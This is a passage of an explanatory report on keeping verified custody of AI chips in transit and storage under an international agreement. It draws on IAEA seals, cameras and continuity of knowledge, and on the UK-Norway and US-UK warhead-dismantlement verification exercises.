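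The best choice also changes once the chips reach facility B. Servers in use need repairs, and each repair would break a seal. Servers in storage could remain sealed for years, but checking thousands of seals would also be a burden. For nuclear material, the IAEA has an alternative called a laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a defined storage area. By the end of 2024, it had installed curtains at five facilities in four states. After an alarm, any server behind the curtain might have been tampered with, so it would probably be worth putting individual seals on the most valuable servers too.

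### Seals that break for innocent reasons

Some seals will fail even if the host doesn't tamper with them. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems together achieved more than 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025, a figure it calculates from the number of failures per use. If one seal in 1,000 failed on each journey, the chance of at least one failure would be 0.2% for a shipment with two seals, 12% with 125 seals and 63% with 1,000. The real failure rates could be higher, because seals on a truck are exposed to vibration, while most IAEA equipment stays in one place.

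At this failure rate, innocent seal failures would put an average of one chip per shipment in doubt, whether inspectors sealed every accelerator or only the servers, crates or trucks. The choice affects how often alarms occur and how many chips each one puts in doubt. Seals on accelerators would cause frequent small alarms. Seals on crates would cause an alarm in about one shipment in 40, with 40 chips in doubt each time. Seals on trucks would cause an alarm in only about one shipment in 500, but each would put half the load in doubt.

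Enclosures can also cause false alarms. Smartt and Gastelum warn that ordinary industrial work can scratch or break the surfaces that are supposed to reveal an attack. A forklift could easily do this to an anodised crate. Inspectors should photograph existing scratches at site A and decide beforehand how deep a new one must be to count as a breach. A strict limit would raise many false alarms, but loosening it would make it easier for a careful intruder to go undetected.

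A seal is more useful if inspectors can still identify it after it is damaged. The IAEA closes some underwater fuel containers with a bolt that contains a random arrangement of metal discs and a separate pin that breaks when someone tries to remove the bolt. An ultrasonic reader can detect the broken pin and still recognise the discs. The inspector then knows that the seal is the original and not a substitute, though not whether it broke by accident or in an attack. An electronic seal that has erased its keys gives the inspector less information, because it can no longer authenticate its log.

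Inspectors should keep every broken seal and record where it broke. Over many journeys, one failure among 25 crates would be unremarkable. If seals failed independently at a rate of one in 1,000, three or more would fail by chance on the same journey only about twice in a million journeys. But a single rough road could damage three seals at once, so three failures would justify an investigation without being enough to accuse anyone.

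Customs officers may have a legal reason to open a crate. EUIPO's *Electronic Seals*, a guide from the European Union's intellectual property office, describes freight-container seals that store the route and cargo details, raise an alarm if tampered with, and can be read during customs inspections. An officer who trusted that information might leave the crate shut. If the officer still wanted to open it, an inspector travelling with the load could watch, record the old seal's number and apply a new seal before the truck left.

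If customs officers open a crate without an inspector present, their stamp would explain why the seal was broken but would not establish what happened to the servers. The stamp is still quite useful if the suspect is a company. But if the suspect is the state that employs the officers, inspectors would have to re-check the crate as if the opening were unexplained.

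## Continuity of knowledge from one check to the next

To re-check one crate, inspectors have to unpack five servers, connect them to power and read 40 chips. Seals are meant to spare them that work. If nobody opened the crate, what the inspectors learned at site A is still true at facility B.

Continuity of knowledge is justified confidence that an item verified once is still the same, unaltered item, without measuring it again. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, call it an outcome, not a process. The chain of custody is the arrangement of crates, seals, guards and signatures meant to produce that outcome, and it can fail. If every guard signs every handover but an electronic seal loses its log in transit, the custody paperwork is complete, but inspectors cannot be sure the 40 chips it sealed are unaltered. Inspectors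 can also lose continuity of knowledge suddenly, as they did when North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009 (Georgia Tech, *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*).

Re-verifying a chip at facility B, by measuring it again, would show that it is the one enrolled at facility A, but not what happened to it during the 48 hours in between. Re-verification can therefore replace only part of the knowledge the inspectors have lost.

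### The argument and its weak points

Inspectors who accept a crate unopened are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. They authenticated the chips at the start.
2. A complete boundary has surrounded the chips ever since.
3. Anyone who crossed the boundary would have left evidence.
4. They have read that evidence correctly and found no crossing.

If all four are true, the chips are the ones the inspectors authenticated, and nobody has altered them. If any one is doubtful, the chips may still be fine, but the inspectors no longer have a good reason to think so.

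The first premise matters because an intact seal shows only that the contents have not changed since sealing, so anything unverified at that point remains unverified. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes inspectors using seals to "freeze" material until they can measure it. Inspectors who ran out of time at site A could do the same with the last ten servers. If those servers turned out to be replicas at site B, the intact seals would show that the swap happened before the servers left A.

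The boundary must have no gaps in space, even in places that are hard to see. The IAEA can examine a heavy cask of spent fuel once and then seal it to something immovable, so that inspectors don't have to lift it to look underneath. Inspectors could fix stored crates to the floor of facility B in the same way. Richter wrote in 2008 that checking containers still lacked attention, long after cameras and seals had become routine. The boundary must also have no gaps in time. As the chips move from a data hall to a crate, a truck and a vault, a gap opens whenever one boundary ends before the next begins.

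Evidence of a crossing also has to last until someone reads it. Richter describes a radiation monitor designed to store five days of readings and then overwrite the oldest. If its link to the outside failed and nobody came for a week, the first two days of readings would be lost.

Inspectors can misread evidence by seeing a loss where there is none or by missing a real one. A broken seal or a strange picture does not by itself show that anything is missing, and the IAEA settles such anomalies by measuring the material again. A cheat may also tamper with the evidence before inspectors can examine it. Franssen, Islam and colleagues report in *Maintaining continuity of knowledge on safeguards samples* that a 1990 test at the IAEA's own laboratory found several ways to alter a sample after an inspector took it and before it arrived for analysis. The same could happen to seals and photographs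 that inspectors carry home from facility B, so these need their own chain of custody.

### Drawing the boundaries as a flowchart

*Boundary-Based Approach to Chain of Custody*, by Krementz, Cunningham and colleagues, describes a five-step method for finding gaps in custody before anything moves. Their group, the US-UK Infrastructure Monitoring Working Group, developed the method for use in dismantling nuclear warheads.

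1. **Requirements.** Both sides list what they need. Inspectors want to detect diversion, substitution and tampering with their equipment, while the host wants to protect its secrets, safety rules and work schedule.
2. **Processes.** They list every operation that could affect the item.
3. **Categories.** They label each operation. A static process leaves the item where it is, a transit process moves it in a closed container, and a dynamic process opens or changes the container or the item.
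4. **Boundaries.** They choose what surrounds the item at each stage. This could be a room, a crate, or an area that people and tools may enter while cameras watch.
5. **Measures.** They assign a seal, camera, sensor or person to every opening in each boundary.

The result is a flowchart with icons that mark where inspectors apply, check and remove each measure. Mistakes in the first two steps carry through to everything after them. The chart for the example shipment might contain the following stages.

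| Stage | Process | Boundary | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers wait in racks at site A | Static | Walls and doors of the data hall | Seal the side doors and watch the main one |
| Staff remove, test and crate the servers | Dynamic | Cordoned packing area with one exit | Enrol the chips, film the exit, seal the crates |
| Trucks drive to facility B | Transit | Crates inside truck bodies | Seal the trucks at A and check those seals at B |
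| Crates wait in the receiving bay | Static | Crates inside a locked bay | Check the crate seals and film the bay |
| Staff unpack the servers | Dynamic | Cordoned area with one exit | Remove the crate seals and film the exit |
| Servers sit in storage | Static | Walls, floor and door of the vault | Seal the door and run the cameras |

The servers are most exposed in the second and fifth stages, when they are out of their racks or crates and guarded only by people and cameras. Inspectors can limit the exposure by closing each new boundary before opening the old one. They would seal every crate before it left the packing area and start the vault's cameras before removing the first crate seal.

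Krementz and colleagues expect dynamic processes to be the hardest to monitor, because inspectors traditionally may not enter a room where staff open a weapon. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* describes one way to address this, a controlled boundary around the work that reveals diversion but hides sensitive details. A chip owner could probably let inspectors stand in the packing area after covering or removing the storage drives.

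The group tried its method in case studies of dismantlement in a cordoned-off part of a weapons plant. It concluded that people should finish mapping the process before anyone discusses seals or cameras, and that newcomers need someone to explain the chart's icons. The group gives no figures for how much cheating a finished chart would catch, and calls its method only one possible approach. Still, drawing the chart takes little effort, and a missing boundary is much easier to fix on paper than at a working site.

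### Months in a storage vault

The journey takes two days, but the chips could stay in facility B's vault for years, and keeping inspectors there the whole time would be too expensive. In 2024 the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verifications in the field at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two visits a year to each. Devices have to do the monitoring in the months between visits. Scher and colleagues cite an IAEA count of more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide.

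The vault should have as few openings as possible, and those that staff seldom use should be sealed. Cameras cover the periods when someone has a legitimate reason to go in. The IAEA's 2011 handbook requires the cameras to view the whole area of interest and take pictures often enough to capture any removal at least twice, so that reviewers can tell which way the item went.

If two people could carry a server from the nearest shelf to the door in one minute, each camera would need to take a picture at least every 30 seconds. At that rate, it would take 2,880 pictures a day, or about 259,000 in 90 days, and an inspector who spent one second on each would need 72 hours to review them. According to Richter, software that selects only pictures that show a change can cut the number by a factor of up to 20, which could reduce the review to under four hours. The software would also leave out pictures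 in which the change was too small for it to detect.

Small objects are a problem for the cameras too, because an item must fill enough of the picture to be recognisable. Someone might carry an accelerator module out of the vault in a toolbox without looking suspicious on film. The servers should therefore stay in sealed crates or wrapping inside the vault, so that a thief has to take something large or break a seal.

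#### Proving that a picture is genuine

An IAEA surveillance camera digitises each picture inside a sealed housing and uses a secret key to add a code that no longer matches if someone changes the picture later. The camera also encrypts the picture and stores a copy in the housing. Because the camera does this before the picture leaves the housing, inspectors do not have to trust the cables, computers and networks beyond it. A host that controls them could delay or delete a transmission, but could not alter the picture unnoticed, and the copy in the camera would survive. Richter points out that ordinary contractors can therefore service the rest of the system.

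A matching code proves that the camera took the picture, but not that the camera had a clear view of the vault. Someone could hold a photograph of the undisturbed vault in front of the lens, and the camera would authenticate the resulting picture. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to counter such tricks. Someone could also make the record inconclusive by turning off the lights, so the IAEA has battery-powered backup lamps.

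A host could also cut the power and wait for a camera's battery to run out. The camera module Richter describes, now an old model, could run on its battery for ten days when taking a picture every ten minutes, but for only one day when taking one every minute. Inspectors therefore need to learn of a power cut quickly. Many IAEA systems send "state of health" data on faults and possible tampering, and by 2011 the agency's data centre was collecting these data every night. A host that objects to live pictures of its vault can ask to have them delayed, but Richter recommends still sending the health data immediately.

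#### Sensors and visits

Much of the IAEA's work at storage sites relies on detecting radiation. A detector at a doorway can register spent fuel passing through, even in a container. An H100 emits no such signal, so inspectors would need door switches, scales and seals. Finch and colleagues suggest weighing loads at the entrances to a nuclear repository. A floor scale at facility B's door would easily detect a 103-kilogram server, but a single module among a technician's tools would be harder to detect. It also helps to link an electronic seal to a camera, so that opening the seal can trigger a picture.

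The interval between visits determines how late inspectors could learn of a theft. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of roughly a bomb's worth within one month. If inspectors visited the vault monthly and collected the pictures by hand, servers stolen the day after a visit could be missing for four weeks before anyone knew, however good the cameras were. Chip theft needs faster detection than uranium diversion because an H100 could be running within hours of reaching another data centre, whereas uranium takes time to turn into a weapon. Facility B should therefore transmit its data at least daily, and inspectors can use their visits to check the devices.

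### When two layers are worth less than two

Suppose a door seal and a camera each miss one break-in in 20. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same break-in one time in 400. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would lower the figure to one in 8,000.

Now suppose one technician services every device and might take a bribe. If the technician accounts for one percentage point of each layer's 5% miss rate, the host gets past both layers at least 1% of the time, however different the devices are. The table compares this with a worse case, in which half of each layer's misses have a shared cause.

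| Misses from a shared cause | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1 point of the 5% | 5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 2.5 points of the 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

If the layers are independent, adding a second one cuts the chance of missing a break-in by a factor of 20. In the worst case in the table, it only about halves that chance, and a third layer is hardly worth buying.

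A shared power supply can defeat both layers at once, as a shared technician can, but a power cut leaves a gap in the records. If inspectors treat every long gap as a possible break-in and re-check the chips, the host gains little by causing one. If they get used to excusing gaps, the host can defeat both layers by switching off the power. A corrupt technician leaves no gap to investigate, so hidden causes like this deserve the most effort.

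Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a possible diversion route with two devices that have no "common tampering or failure mode", such as a seal and a camera. It may be harder to keep the people who develop and test the devices independent of each other. In *Applying Knowledge Retention to Preserve a Core Safeguards Technical Area*, Peter-Stein, Smartt and Corbin (2019) describe a small field that needs an unusual mix of skills and is losing its experts to retirement. Their employer, Sandia, developed the COBRA seal and also tests equipment that others have developed. Two devices from different makers could share an unnoticed weakness if the same few specialists had worked out the possible attacks on both.

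The example shipment has a similar weakness if one inspector applies both the crate seals and the truck seals at site A. Two inspectors from different countries could divide the work at almost no extra cost. But each added layer brings its own false alarms.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the comparison between the rows is more reliable than any number in them. Richter notes that nobody can calculate a probability of detection for a facility where inspectors make no quantitative measurements, and a vault watched by seals and cameras is one of these facilities.

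### Spent fuel in a closed repository

Inspectors who lose continuity of knowledge can remeasure most nuclear material, but they will not be able to remeasure spent fuel in a closed underground repository.

In October 2026 Finland granted the first operating licence for such a repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The operator, Posiva, plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, at no more than 60 a year, and to backfill and close the site after the 2120s. It has not announced when it will start, and the Finnish regulator must inspect the facility before it does.

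Inspectors can last see the fuel at the encapsulation plant, where staff put it into canisters. After that, Finch and colleagues write, safeguards will depend on continuity of knowledge more than ever before. They recommend several independent measures at every entrance to a repository, because no single measure can reliably detect a diversion or rule one out. They also suggest two independent seals on each transport cask. They expect the operator's staff to both apply and remove these seals, which would relax the IAEA's present rule and give the inspected party more control over the evidence.

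Even identifying a canister is difficult. An engraved number could start corrosion in a container that has to last for millennia. Weight and heat are poor identifiers because the operator will probably load the canisters to be similar in both. One proposal is to mill grooves into the inside of each lid and read them with ultrasound. Each reading should take about five minutes, or five hours a year at Posiva's planned maximum rate.

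After the repository closes, the surrounding rock serves as the container, and inspectors have no door to seal. The state declares a restricted zone around the repository where nobody may dig, and inspectors watch for digging. If they later doubted what was in a canister, they could not resolve that doubt by monitoring the zone.

It makes sense to settle every doubt before the irreversible step. The IAEA's glossary describes a near-real-time system that compares the operator's declarations with data from the agency's own instruments. The operator gets notice to proceed, for example to weld a canister shut, only when the data are complete and the two sets match.

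### The last identity check for a chip

An H100 can answer a fresh challenge as long as it works. If inspectors lose continuity of knowledge on a crate, they can switch on five servers and find out within hours whether the right 40 chips are there. An agreement therefore doesn't need repository-grade layers just to preserve the identity of working chips in transit. It needs stronger layers for facts that a later reading can't recover, such as whether a chip ran, and for chips that may no longer work when they arrive.

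*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. Sampling works for most of a chip's life because inspectors who miss a substitution in one round may catch it in the next. They should check every chip at destruction because there will be no later round.

The last identity check has to happen in the room where the chips are destroyed, immediately before destruction. Even a perfect reading on arrival at facility B is not enough, because the host could swap the chips overnight, shred 1,000 broken H100s in the morning and keep the working ones. Nobody could get a signed response from the fragments.

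Some delay is unavoidable because an H100 must be in a running server to sign a challenge, and staff then have to shut the server down, pull out the tray of accelerators and detach eight modules. During those minutes the inspectors depend entirely on continuity of knowledge, as they would for a buried canister, so the same precautions make sense even over a few metres. Two inspectors should keep the modules in sight, a camera with its own power supply should film them, and no other accelerators should be in the room. Photographing each circuit board beside its server and again at the shredder would add a check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

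Inspectors could also apply the rule for welding canisters to the shredder, keeping it locked until every reading matches the register. If a module fails the check, they can seal it in a box and leave it intact until they know why it failed.

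## Custody of an item inspectors may not examine

A host may have honest reasons to keep inspectors away from its servers, even if every chip is where it should be. Nuclear weapons inspectors face an extreme form of this problem. A state that has agreed to dismantle a warhead must show that the object in the container is a warhead, but it can't let anyone look inside because the design is secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries build nuclear weapons, so the state could not legally show the design to inspectors from a country that has none.

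Arms-control specialists use managed access when inspectors may not examine an item directly. Its inspection rules let the host shield secrets while the inspector still confirms what the host declared. British and American teams held four major managed-access exercises at their own nuclear weapons plants between 2002 and 2011.

### What a chip owner might want to hide

The H100 is a commercial product, so an inspector examining one learns little that a customer doesn't already know. The owner's secrets are mostly in the equipment around it. The server's drives may hold customers' files or the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers the model learned in training and the main thing a rival would need to run a copy. Logs, machine names and stickers may reveal who rents the server. A nearby rack might contain an unannounced prototype. The H100's own memory is less of a worry because it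 loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

A secret is harder to protect if an inspector can memorise it. An inspector could remember one dimension of a warhead, or a customer's name read off a sticker, and a search at the door would not prevent this. The same search protects the weights of a large model fairly well, because they can fill hundreds of gigabytes and stealing them requires a device or a network connection.

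### A mock bomb in Norway

In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, became the first such pair of states to study how they could jointly verify the dismantlement of a warhead. Their project, the UK-Norway Initiative, held its largest exercise in Norway in June 2009 and described it in *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010).

Norway and Britain swapped roles, partly to avoid passing on weapons knowledge. Norwegians played the hosts from "Torland", a nuclear-armed state with ten "Odin" bombs left to dismantle. British experts played inspectors from "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons, and followed one bomb through several days of dismantlement and into a monitored store. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

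The Torland hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches, and searched each inspector with a metal detector. Guards and escorts accompanied the inspectors past marked exclusion zones and covered objects. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read. Torland also supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors watched.

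The inspectors first swept the empty rooms for radiation and sealed them. They then monitored everything that went in or out, except the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts. They glued glitter in a random pattern onto each of the host's seals so that nobody could swap one unnoticed. They compared photographs of the patterns in their office outside the secure area, flicking between old and new images.

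Both sides checked the closed containers with an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only whether it passes an agreed test. A detector recorded the container's gamma rays, and a program compared them with those of the declared material. The device then showed a green or red light and deleted the data. The teams got a green light all four times they used it.

The inspectors reported with high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, but they could not confirm that any of them was an Odin bomb. A green light meant that the container held the right kind of radioactive material, which a fake could also contain. Torland provided censored records and let a few inspectors see the bomb's outer casing, but neither was proof. The initiative calls this the "initialisation problem". Custody can preserve a fact that inspectors established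 at the start, but these inspectors could not establish that the objects were bombs.

Several of the practical difficulties would also arise at site A. Torland had too few staff to escort and help the inspectors at the same time. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction, which is another reason not to rely on truck seals alone. They also couldn't seal the covered tools that staff needed for the dismantlement, even though a cover might have hidden a container for smuggling material out.

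Negotiation took longer than either team expected. Both believed they had settled most issues on a preparatory visit in December 2008, but later found many details still open. The hosts also learned that several individually harmless answers could together reveal a secret, so the initiative suggests that hosts agree to requests only in principle until they have received all of them. The same could happen with the 1,000 H100s. A full list of serial numbers with each chip's position and network links would describe the host's computing cluster, even though one serial number reveals almost nothing.

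Both teams finished the exercise highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what the initiative describes as obvious weaknesses in the technology and in the host's security. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. The teams had become friendlier during the week, and some of the confidence they reported in 2009 may have been trust. Researchers from the initiative and King's College London later studied the difference in exercises with students, and Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, expect secrecy to be an obstacle to complete confidence.

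### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries repeated part of the scenario in the United Kingdom with an obstructive host. This time British experts played Torland and Norwegians played the inspectors. The planners told the hosts to put security first, behave as if they had never dealt with inspectors, and wait for requests instead of offering information. The initiative describes the exercise in *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification*.

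Torland refused to provide maps of the site or details of how it had built the container. It also kept its transport vehicles and timetable secret and did not let inspectors watch the bomb being moved. Citing explosives and radiation rules, it allowed only four inspectors into the storage building at a time, for 75 minutes. The safety rules were genuine, but Torland also wanted small groups and short visits because they made inspectors easier to control. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied only to the room with the container, but Torland counted all time in the building. The inspectors therefore spent much of each visit changing into protective clothing.

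The inspectors saw the container, and one checked its seals, but they left without knowing how someone might divert material from the building and with little confidence in what they had learned. The initiative concludes that a cooperative host makes inspection more successful. The comparison with 2009 is loose, because the planners wanted the second host to be difficult and gave the inspectors a different task. The second exercise still shows that a host can weaken an inspection considerably without breaking a rule or lying.

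An agreement can specify procedures, but it can't require a host to be friendly. The initiative's 2015 paper argues that only agreed, unambiguous procedures protect either side if the other's behaviour changes. For a chip transfer, the procedures should at least state when any time limit begins.

Procedures can also be too rigid. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the American nuclear weapons agency, describes two visits in its report on 15 years of work with the United Kingdom. In 2002 the British weapons plant at Burghfield let specially briefed staff hold limited discussions with visitors, and the staff revealed nothing sensitive despite some searching questions. In 2006 staff at the American Pantex plant read out prepared answers, and the visitors initially wondered whether they were talking to real employees.

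### A room within a room

The two exercises in 2009 and 2010 involved no actual weapons material. In November 2011, British and American teams dismantled a realistic mock warhead with real nuclear material and simulated explosives in a working British nuclear facility. Inspectors could not be in the room during the dismantlement or film it, and they couldn't identify every way out of the building because the hosts would not give them detailed plans.

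*The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* describes how the teams dealt with this by building a second, temporary boundary that both sides understood.

1. **Walls.** Freestanding panels surrounded the work area, with a gap between them and the real walls. Adhesive seals with their own random patterns joined the panels. Cameras near the floor watched the gap, so they could detect anyone approaching the real walls but could not see the work.
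2. **Ceiling.** Fire rules did not allow the panels to reach the ceiling. Cameras mounted high up looked across it, with their view restricted so that they could not see down into the work area.
3. **Floor.** Inspectors photographed the floor before and after the work. No camera covered it in between.
4. **Door.** Cameras and radiation portals in the corridor monitored people entering and leaving. At night, inspectors sealed the door with a polystyrene bar and foil that anyone could break in a fire but could not easily repair.
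5. **Equipment.** Each camera sat in a tamper-indicating enclosure, in view of at least one other camera.

Inspectors searched the area before the warhead arrived and again after the hosts had packed all its parts. In between, they could return only at the start and end of each day to check the door and collect data.

The designers concluded that the approach worked but that the individual technologies needed more development. The boundary depended heavily on cameras, and seals would only partly have made up for losing them. Photographs of the panels were not sharp enough to show tampering reliably. Someone could still have removed radioactive material in covered toolboxes or supposedly empty containers, because heavy shielding could hide it from handheld detectors. The hosts also had to review every image before releasing it, which took longer than either team expected and left the inspectors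 less time to investigate anything odd. The designers give no detection rate, so the trial is better evidence that such a room is workable than that it would catch a determined cheat.

A chip owner could put up similar panels at site A while staff removed customers' drives from the servers. Radiation portals would not detect H100s, so inspectors would need to search bags and toolboxes at the exit. Unlike the warhead inspectors, they could also wait until the drives were out and then check every chip's identity through a signed response. If someone had swapped a module behind the panels, the response would reveal it, provided the inspectors already had the original chip's key on record.

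### Starting custody before the plant

American officials considered the initialisation problem more than a decade before the Norwegian exercise. *Transparency in nuclear warhead dismantlement* (1996) describes a "limited chain of custody", which would follow a warhead from the day its owner declared it surplus until its nuclear material was in storage. Inspectors would not enter the dismantlement area, but radiation measurements before and after dismantlement could help confirm that the parts had come from the warhead.

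The US Department of Energy compared this approach with more intrusive ones in *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997), a study of how Russian inspectors might monitor Pantex. The table gives the department's ratings for inspections in which the two countries shared only lightly classified information.

| What inspectors monitor | Confidence in dismantlement | Risk of leaking secrets | Cost up to first inspection | Later cost |
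|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, and transport to the gate of the dismantlement area | Low | Low | $2.5 million | $120,000 per inspection |
| The same, plus everyone and everything entering or leaving part of that area | Moderate | Low to moderate | $12 million | $5.5 million a year |
| Storage, and the warhead's route to the door of the dismantlement room | Moderate | Moderate | $6.5 million | $200,000 per inspection |
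| The same, plus the dismantlement itself | Moderate | High | $6.5 million | $200,000 per inspection |

Watching the dismantlement raised the risk of a leak without improving the confidence rating. This makes sense, because if the host covers everything sensitive, an inspector inside the room may see little more than one at the door. When more classified information could be disclosed, the confidence rating for watching rose to high. The ratings are one study group's judgement, and the costs are rough planning figures.

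The study's chapter *Warhead Dismantlement Monitoring Options* describes the third option, in which inspectors would search the transport vehicle before loading, check the seals, follow the warhead to the dismantlement room, search that room and wait outside. Explosives rules would limit the number of inspectors in any case. The Department of Energy's limits are eight observers in one type of room and four in another.

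The study's most useful conclusion for chips is the department's suggestion to start custody before the warhead reaches Pantex, while it is still on a missile or in a military depot. An X-ray at Pantex could show that the object was a warhead, but it would also reveal the design. A state is unlikely to keep fakes on the missiles it relies on for its defence, so the place where inspectors first see the object is evidence of what it is.

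A server doing paid work in a data hall is more convincing than one in a warehouse. The replicas in the Super Micro case, as prosecutors describe it, would have been much harder to pass off as real if inspectors had first seen the servers while customers were using them. Inspectors at site A should therefore note which racks are running before staff switch anything off. They can do this without learning what the servers are computing.

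The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in December 2014, took up these questions with a larger group of more than 25 countries. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) divides the path from a deployed weapon to the disposal of its parts into 14 steps and focuses on five of them, from storage at the dismantlement plant to storage of the separated parts. It treats dismantlement as a black box, with a sealed container going in and sealed containers coming out.

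The partnership concluded that existing inspection methods and technologies that might be adapted "should make possible" multilateral monitoring of dismantlement while protecting secrets. It found established ways to keep custody of the containers, but said that information barriers needed more work. The partnership assumed that the inspected state would cooperate fully, so its conclusion doesn't apply to a host like Torland in 2010.

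IPNDV went on to hold five exercises and technology demonstrations in 2018 and 2019. NuDiVe, a dismantlement exercise in 2022, took thousands of working hours, according to its organisers. But NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* notes that no multilateral effort has ever verified the dismantlement of a real warhead. Seals and cameras have a long record in IAEA safeguards, but groups of countries have only rehearsed using them to verify warhead dismantlement.

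### Equipment that both sides must trust

Every measurement in these exercises required a device that one side could have rigged. A host fears that an inspector's detector or laptop might record secret information, and an inspector fears that a host's device will show a green light whatever is in the container. Arms-control specialists call the host's check of a device certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the device. An inspector who opens a certified device could add a transmitter, and a host who stores an authenticated device overnight could change its program.

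Inspectors and hosts argued over authentication in the 2011 exercise. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a review by two participating laboratories, Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016). The inspectors thought authentication was their responsibility and did not expect to explain their decisions. The hosts wanted an equal say, partly because a botched check could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' requests controlling, and the hosts began to doubt the inspectors' sincerity.

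#### Joint design

If both sides design a device together, neither has to accept a device from the other that it can't inspect. The United Kingdom and Norway designed their information barrier this way, using ordinary electronic components that are easy to inspect. They also wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level programming language and one in low-level code close to machine instructions, to learn which was easier to check.

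Joint design is slow. Work on the device began in 2007, and by 2015 it could test in a laboratory whether plutonium was weapons-grade, but the initiative still described it as a research tool. Each new function made the device more complex and so harder to check. A shared design also can't prove that a particular unit follows it, because someone may have changed a component during manufacture or storage.

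#### Random selection

Random selection addresses the risk that someone has rigged an individual unit. In the 2010 exercise, Torland offered a batch of seals and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away and destroyed it in testing. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight until the hosts applied the seals.

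Suppose a host offers ten identical readers for checking chips, and inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. If the host has rigged all ten, a competent examination will find the fault. If it has rigged five, the inspectors have a 50% chance of taking apart a rigged reader, and a 28% chance of using a rigged one while examining an unaltered one. If it has rigged only one, the host has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of being caught. These odds are poor for a host that has to cheat on every shipment, but perhaps acceptable to one that needs to succeed only once and can blame a faulty part if caught.

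The method also fails if someone swaps the unit after inspectors choose it. In 2010 both sides lost sight of the plastic bag at some points on the way to the container. If every unit has the same hidden flaw, choosing more units does not help, because inspectors can find the flaw only by recognising it.

#### Inspection of spares

The UK-Norway information barrier consists of separate modules. Before use, an inspector can ask the host to replace any module with a spare, and can then take the removed module away to examine it. After use, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the data, because it might still contain secrets. A cheating host would most want to alter that same module, so inspectors have to rely on selecting it at random and watching it from selection until use.

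#### The same problem with chips

Inspectors who want to start a server from their own drive face the same objection as inspectors who bring a radiation detector, because the drive could copy data or leave malicious software behind. To address this, both sides could agree on the software, prepare ten identical drives and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to keep. Checking a drive's contents against an agreed hash is much easier than checking a detector, although the drive's firmware could still hide something.

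Signed answers reduce the problem further. An inspector has to trust a detector's green light, but can check a chip's signature on another computer. The host could therefore use its own laptop to send the inspector's random number to the chip, check the answer for secrets, and then give it to the inspector. If the laptop altered the answer, the signature check would fail.

A signature does not show where the signing chip is, so inspectors would have to make sure the laptop had no hidden radio or other connection. This is a smaller task than checking everything the laptop does. They could select the laptop at random from several, as with the readers, or use it in a room that blocks radio signals.

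### Which warhead lessons apply to chips

The warhead exercises rest on several premises, and chips meet only some of them.

The first problem, initialisation, is that inspectors can't confirm what the item is without learning a secret. A working H100 in a suitable server avoids this because it can sign a fresh challenge, so inspectors can identify it without an information barrier. The problem remains for dead chips, older chips without a signing key, prototypes, and any chip whose maker the inspectors don't trust. If a host covers an unreleased accelerator, for example, inspectors can't tell whether the cover hides a row of H100s. The host could seal the prototype in a separate crate on camera and let inspectors weigh it, but this would only limit how many H100s the crate could hide.

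Warhead inspectors assume that the secret is part of the object and can't be removed, but a chip owner can remove or wipe the drives and clear the logs before anyone inspects the server. The host can check for itself that the data are gone, so inspectors don't need to verify the wipe. They should insist that staff finish it at site A before enrolment, because a wipe after the journey could erase evidence of what happened on the way. If staff remove the drives, the register should list the servers as travelling without them. If logs from site A might be needed later, the two sides could keep them in a jointly sealed box instead of erasing them.

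A larger difference is the number of items to inspect. Luvania's inspectors spent days on one bomb. In 2010, four people made two 75-minute visits for a single container, which took ten hours of inspectors' time in total. At that rate, the 25 crates in the example shipment would take 250 hours, so chip inspections need standard procedures that staff can repeat quickly. Repeating inspections often also helps, because inspectors can check only a sample, negotiators can correct a bad procedure after the first few shipments, and the cost of designing trusted equipment is spread over many uses.

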